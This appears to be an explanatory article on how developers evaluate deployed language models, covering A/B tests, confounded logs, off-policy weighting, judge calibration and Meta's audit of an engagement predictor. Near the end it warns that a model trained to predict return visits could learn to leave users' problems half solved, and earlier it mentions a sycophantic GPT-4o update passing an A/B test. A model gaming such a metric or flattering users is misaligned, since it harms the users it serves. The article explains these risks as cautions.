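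Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the developer can still measure the wrong things. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did well in OpenAI's A/B test. Live tests also need many users. If the current model succeeds 70% of the time, a developer needs about 33,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.1-point improvement takes 100 times as many. If the new model is worse, everyone in its group gets worse answers until the test ends. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that each test at Meta needs seven days to produce its main result, and that a typical test settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams want.

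### Why raw logs mislead

Developers already have logs of many models in use, so they can compare the models' success rates with little extra work. But people choose which model to use, and they may bring different tasks to each. For example, if users save their hard tasks for model A, it could have a lower success rate than model B even if it would do better on the same tasks.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks in its log | Logged success rate |
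|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Model B | 85% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

Model A is better than model B at both easy and hard tasks, yet its logged success rate is 12 percentage points lower. If the developer assigned tasks to the models at random and half of all tasks were hard, A would succeed 75% of the time and B 67.5%.

This problem is called confounding. Difficulty affects both which model people choose and how well it does. If the log records difficulty, the developer can compare the models separately on easy and hard tasks, but logs omit many things that influence people's choices. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly.

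Selection can bias an A/B test too, if the developer measures only some of the people in each group. Suppose a support agent satisfies 90% of customers with easy problems and 40% of those with hard ones, or 65% overall if the two groups are the same size. A new version that hands every hard case to a person would satisfy 90% of the customers it keeps, even if it were no better at solving either kind of problem. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe this trade-off at the financial company Nubank, and report satisfaction alongside the share of customers who get help without a person. In their test of an agent for card deliveries, that share rose by 29 percentage points and a satisfaction score rose by 37, so handing over more hard cases can't explain the gain in satisfaction.

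### Weighting logged responses

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new model would do from the old model's logs alone. Let π₀ be the old model, π the new one, and r_i the reward (a rating or a success) that followed response y_i to input x_i. The standard estimator is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(y_i | x_i) / π₀(y_i | x_i)] r_i.

The ratio gives more weight to responses that the new model is more likely to write. It is an importance weight, like the ones that match test items to live requests, but it corrects the mix of responses.

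Suppose the old model asks a clarifying question in 20% of its replies and answers directly in the rest. Questions lead to success 90% of the time and direct answers 50%, so the old model succeeds 58% of the time. If the new model would ask a question in 60% of replies, each logged question gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each direct answer 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimate is 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is the new model's true success rate. User choice doesn't confound this log, because the old model picked each response at random given x. But x has to include everything the model saw, and the log has to contain every kind of response the new model might write.

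Real responses are sequences of tokens, and the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token response 1.1 times as likely, the response gets a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. In a log of a million responses, that one response would almost entirely determine the estimate. With a ratio of 0.9 per token, the weight would be less than a billionth.

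*VESPO* (2026), a paper about training, notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with response length. If each token's ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the effective sample size is about 14% of the log for 200-token responses and about 1/21,000 of it for 1,000-token responses. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reduces the variance in training by ignoring the ratios of tokens that come after the one being updated. This doesn't help when the reward is a rating of the whole response, since every token may have influenced the rating.

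In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used a Llama 3.3 model's responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts as the log. From it they estimated the quality of four alternatives: the same model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger model and a deliberately unhelpful one. For the last three, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. For the rerun of the same model, it should have been 100% but was 26%, which suggests that the recovered probabilities were inaccurate.

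The estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly. Reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the log, and only 19–49% of the logged responses were typical of what the three changed models would write.

Off-policy evaluation makes most sense when nobody can run the new system before release, as with a new medical treatment. A developer can cheaply run a new language model on old prompts, but judging its outputs is expensive. When Landesberg and Narayan did this, a cheap judge's raw scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Calibrating those scores against a sample from a more expensive judge raised the figure to 94%.

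Calibration mattered more for the scores themselves, because the 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the reference value. But it overstated the unhelpful model's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan detected this error by having the expensive judge check a sample of each model's responses, and recommend doing so before trusting any calibrated score. The expensive judge was GPT-5, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

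### Combining logs, replay and a small experiment

To get scores that reflect people's own outcomes, Jin and Syrgkanis combine logs, a small randomised experiment and replay. The logs contain many ratings, but they come from people who chose their models, which can skew comparisons. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning models at random, though it yields few ratings. Replay shows what each model writes in each stored context.

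Let r\*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when people in context x receive output m. The value of model a in that context is

q(x, a) = E[r\*(x, m)], with m drawn by replaying model a on x.

For example, suppose readers in the experiment rate short summaries of some article 0.8 on average and long ones 0.6. If a model writes a short summary 75% of the time in replay, its value for that article is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Each rating therefore helps evaluate every model that might write a similar summary, not only the model that wrote the rated one.

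Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces the same mix of outputs as live use, and the experiment covers all of these outputs.
- The outcome means the same thing in every source, and a given person in a given context would react to an output in the same way.
- Nothing hidden about the user affects the output once the context and model are fixed.
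- The experiment's contexts match those in the population of interest.

The second and fourth are hard for a modern chatbot to meet. If a product's memory changes its replies, the stored context has to include that memory. The proof also covers only a single reply, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden goals shape later messages and so later outputs. It applies only to models that users tried in the experiment.

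The proof doesn't need the logs, but they make r\* more precise when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. They simulated the logs and experiments from scores that a language model had given the summaries. The table shows the average loss from following each method's recommendation instead of using the best model for each article.

| Ratings from the experiment | Ratings from logs | Loss, experiment only | Loss, best method using logs |
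|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

Logs seem to help when there are only 20 randomised ratings and to be unnecessary with 200. But the experiment-only method ignores the logs, so the number of logged ratings can't explain why its two results with 20 randomised ratings differ (0.0170 and 0.0140). That difference is probably due to chance, and it is about as large as the benefit from the logs. With 2,000 logged ratings, a method that used only the logs also matched the best result, so the simulated confounding did little harm in that case.

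In a second test, on software repairs, the best method depended on how much weight the reward gave to whether the repair worked. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that developers should still confirm deployment decisions with a live randomised trial.

### Reusing ratings of an older model

Sometimes people have rated the old model's responses but none of the new one's. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) combines the old ratings with scores from language-model judges, which can score both models. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, averages the judges' scores for the new model and then adds their average error on the old one. This works only if the judges make the same average error on both models.

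Suppose the judges overrate long answers by 0.2 and score short ones correctly. If 20% of the old model's answers are long, the average error is 0.04, so the method subtracts 0.04 from the new model's score. But if 80% of the new model's answers are long, it should subtract 0.16 instead.

OTROPE corrects for this by giving more weight to old responses that resemble the new ones. Let g be the judges' score, h_i the human rating of old response z_i, and z′_j one of N new responses. The estimate is

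V̂ = (1/N) Σ g(z′_j) + Σ w_i [h_i − g(z_i)].

In the example, long answers would receive about 80% of the weight, and the correction would be −0.16 as required.

To choose the weights w_i, OTROPE converts each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning. It then makes the weighted old responses match the new ones using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. In the simplest form, each new response gives a share 1/N of the weight to the nearest old response. In practice, the researchers smooth this assignment to speed up computation.

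Unlike the estimator based on probability ratios, this method doesn't need the models' token probabilities, and it can work even if the old model was unlikely to produce a new response word for word. However, it assigns each new response's weight to the nearest old responses, even if they aren't very near. The proof that the estimate converges on the right answer therefore assumes that old responses cover every region of meaning where new ones occur. It also assumes that the judges make similar errors on responses with similar vectors. This second assumption could fail for a mathematical answer, where one wrong digit changes the human rating but hardly changes the vector. If the judges are accurate enough, the estimate is good even with poor weights.

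Convergence can be slow when the vectors vary in many ways. One part of the error shrinks as n^(−1/d₀), where n is the number of human ratings and d₀ is roughly the number of dimensions in which the responses differ. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many ratings.

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the average error in a model's estimated win rate, in percentage points.

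| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response ratios | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Response ratios with judges | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

OTROPE has the lowest average error in every column, but its results vary more, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its advantage also depended on the set-up. With only 800 human ratings and judges that voted by majority, its error for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 8.3 points, against 9.1 for response ratios with judges. Token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers estimated the ratios with a classifier. True ratios might have done better or worse. Like Jin and Syrgkanis's method, OTROPE covers single replies, not whole conversations.

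### When a score can replace a live test

An offline score can agree well with human ratings and still be a poor basis for releasing a change without a live test. Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, that the developer needs to know whether past changes that raised the offline score also improved the live outcome. This requires many earlier changes of the same kind, each with an offline and a live result, because the result of a single launch may be specific to that change.

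Random error can make the relationship between offline scores and live outcomes look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, a hypothetical support agent, true changes in the offline score explain 60% of the variation in true changes in the live outcome. Noise in both measurements would reduce this to 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24% in the logs. A developer who knows the size of the noise can correct for it and recover the 60%.

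Even with this fairly strong relationship, the developer could decide on few changes from the offline score alone. Suppose they accept a 10% risk that any released change does harm and a 10% risk that any rejected change would have helped. They could release changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 points and reject those that lower it by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, so the other 80% would still need an A/B test.

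A biased judge creates a different problem, which more test questions don't remove. Schultzberg considers a change that raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly labels 90% of the old version's successes but only 87% of the new version's, and 95% of failures for both. The measured success rate would fall by 0.25 points, however large the test.

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 tests of headlines on the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live tests measured clicks. After correction for noise, the ratings explained 2.3% of the variation, and under the rule, every change still needed a live test. This shows that the rule can reject an unsuitable score, but it isn't evidence that offline scores are generally poor, because clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks.

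At Nubank, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found a strong correlation between scores from simulated conversations and live results. Some of the changes they tested were very large, and large changes are easier to predict than small ones. Nubank also ran live tests only on versions that had passed the offline tests, so nobody knows whether the rejected versions would have failed with customers.

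That gap would grow if a developer began releasing changes on offline scores alone, because there would be no live test results to compare with those scores. The scores could then stop predicting live outcomes without anyone noticing. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random sample of these changes.

### Meta's audit of its offline score

Li and colleagues ran this kind of check at Meta, comparing offline predictions with live results for 489 pairs of versions of a conversational assistant, taken from 27 experiments. The versions differed in their training checkpoint or system prompt. The live outcome was the change over seven days in engagement, meaning how much people used the assistant.

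The offline score starts with 4,832 fixed conversation prefixes. Each version of the model writes the next reply, and a classifier estimates the chance that the user would return for a new session within six hours. The raw score is the average difference between two versions' estimates. A formula then predicts the change in engagement from the raw score and three other facts available before launch, including whether the new version belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. If the interval around the prediction includes zero, the system does not predict whether engagement will rise or fall.

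For this to work, three things have to line up:

1. *The label and the outcome.* Returning within six hours has to reflect the engagement that the live experiment measures.
2. *The classifier and the new model's behaviour.* A classifier trained on old replies has to respond correctly to replies unlike any it has seen.
3. *The test conversations and the experiment.* The chosen conversations and the final formula have to preserve the differences that appear among real users.

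A later step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one. For instance, better test conversations won't help if returning users are the wrong thing to predict. The audit tests all the steps together and doesn't check the first two separately.

The main test uses the last 113 comparisons, from eight experiments that ran after Li and colleagues had fixed the formula. They summarise accuracy as

F1 = 2C / (P + O),

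where P is the number of calls the offline system made, O the number of live results that were statistically significant, and C the number of calls that matched a significant result in direction. The full system made 75 calls, of which 58 matched, and there were 68 significant live results. Its F1 is therefore 116/143, or 81.1%. The raw score's was 34.3%.

| | Comparisons | Raw score, right / reversed | Full system, right / reversed | Raw F1 | Full F1 |
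|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same tier | 78 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 113 | 24 / 31 | 58 / 0 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

The fall from 31 reversed calls to none comes entirely from comparisons between tiers, as do 32 of the 34 additional correct calls. The tier label seems to be responsible. In the previous batch of 90 comparisons, the raw score pointed the wrong way in all 22 comparisons between tiers, and the full system got all 22 right. The reversals came back when Li and colleagues removed the tier label from the formula, and the label alone gave the right direction every time. The developers knew each model's tier before any test, so much of the correction used information that wasn't in the conversations.

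Within a tier, the gain was 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled whole experiments. Because that range includes zero, the audit doesn't establish that the full system is better than the raw score within a tier. This is an important limitation because Meta uses the system mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. Across both later batches, the system made 54 calls within a tier, and 25 matched a significant live result. The live experiments reversed none of the calls, and some of the other 29 may have reflected real effects too small for the experiments to detect.

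Schultzberg's work shows why each tier's results should be reported separately. It describes two kinds of change. The offline score predicts nothing within either kind, but it explains 81% of the variation when a developer pools them. The pooled figure can be high just because the score distinguishes one kind of change from the other.

The raw score had worked much better in 75 earlier comparisons between tiers, where it was right 57 times and reversed the order 6 times. The 22 later models it misjudged had raw scores far above almost all the earlier ones. The few earlier examples in that range had also been misjudged. A developer who had checked the score only against ordinary past changes would have trusted it most for the high-scoring models it misjudged.

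Other evidence in the audit is more favourable. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the full system had an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline tests in use at Meta had 46.7%. Declining to make uncertain calls also reduced reversals on the earliest 286 comparisons, to 8 from the 18 that occurred when the raw score was used for every call.

Li and colleagues computed all the offline scores before the experiments began, so the live results couldn't influence them. But they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the results were known. The 113 comparisons also aren't independent, because several can share the same users. When each experiment is given equal weight, the full system's F1 is 63.0% and the raw score's is 16.0%.

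### Choosing telling turns and simulating more

Many stored messages, such as greetings, are little help in comparing two models because almost any model can answer them. Li and colleagues had a language model read whole conversations and rate each message on how much the next reply could affect the user's progress and whether a strong and a weak assistant would probably respond differently. Messages that required planning, careful use of context or recovery from a misunderstanding scored highly. They cut each conversation at its highest-scoring message and ranked conversations by how many high-scoring messages they contained and how high those scores were.

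On 130 comparisons from six experiments, the 100 highest-ranked conversations gave an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random ones. With 1,000 conversations, the advantage shrank to 2.9 points. These figures aren't comparable with those from the main test because they use a more lenient scoring rule.

The random conversations came from the same pool, so the gain comes from selecting informative conversations rather than from where they are cut. A separate comparison found almost no difference between cutting at the most informative message (66.2%) and at the last one (65.3%), though the sets of conversations also differed. Like other tests that favour hard cases, a set chosen this way can distinguish two models efficiently but can't estimate success rates in ordinary use.

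The researchers also had a user simulator continue each conversation. With the 1,000 highest-ranked conversations, F1 rose from 68.2% with no simulated turns to 81.9% with three, then fell to 81.2% with four and 76.2% with eight. For a fixed amount of scoring, extending conversations improved F1 more than adding new ones. Continuing 250 conversations for three turns gave an F1 of 79.8%, slightly better than the 77.6% from scoring a single reply to each of the 5,000 conversations in the pool.

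Li and colleagues picked these settings using the same comparisons they report. On a broader set of 218 comparisons from 11 experiments, three simulated turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit may not be real. Simulation also didn't fix the reversed scores. In the batch with the 22 reversals, the raw score's F1 was 0% with single replies and at most 4.3% with simulated turns. Simulated turns didn't meaningfully improve OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour either.

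### What a return visit proves

If Meta's system had matched every live experiment, that would have shown only that it can predict engagement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "engagement is not user welfare". Someone may return within six hours because the assistant solved one problem and they have another, or because its first answer didn't work. Both visits get the same label in the classifier's training data. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, the live outcome counts a customer who gets back in touch within seven days as a failure, so a quick return lowers the support agent's score but raises the assistant's.

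Predicting return visits more accurately would make this worse if developers used the prediction as a training target, because a model could learn to leave problems half solved. To tell good returns from bad ones, a developer could check a random sample to see whether people came back with the same problem, or ask them later whether the advice had worked. The developer could then use those results as the live outcome in an A/B test, and the offline score would have to predict them instead of return visits.

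Averages can also hide benefits to small groups. Suppose a new version raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall success rate rises by 0.2 points, which would take more than 800,000 users in each arm of the experiment to detect under the assumptions used earlier. Li and colleagues warn that an offline score could screen out such a version before it reached a live test. They recommend that people review low-scoring versions instead of rejecting them automatically, and that Meta use the score to decide what to test, not what to launch.
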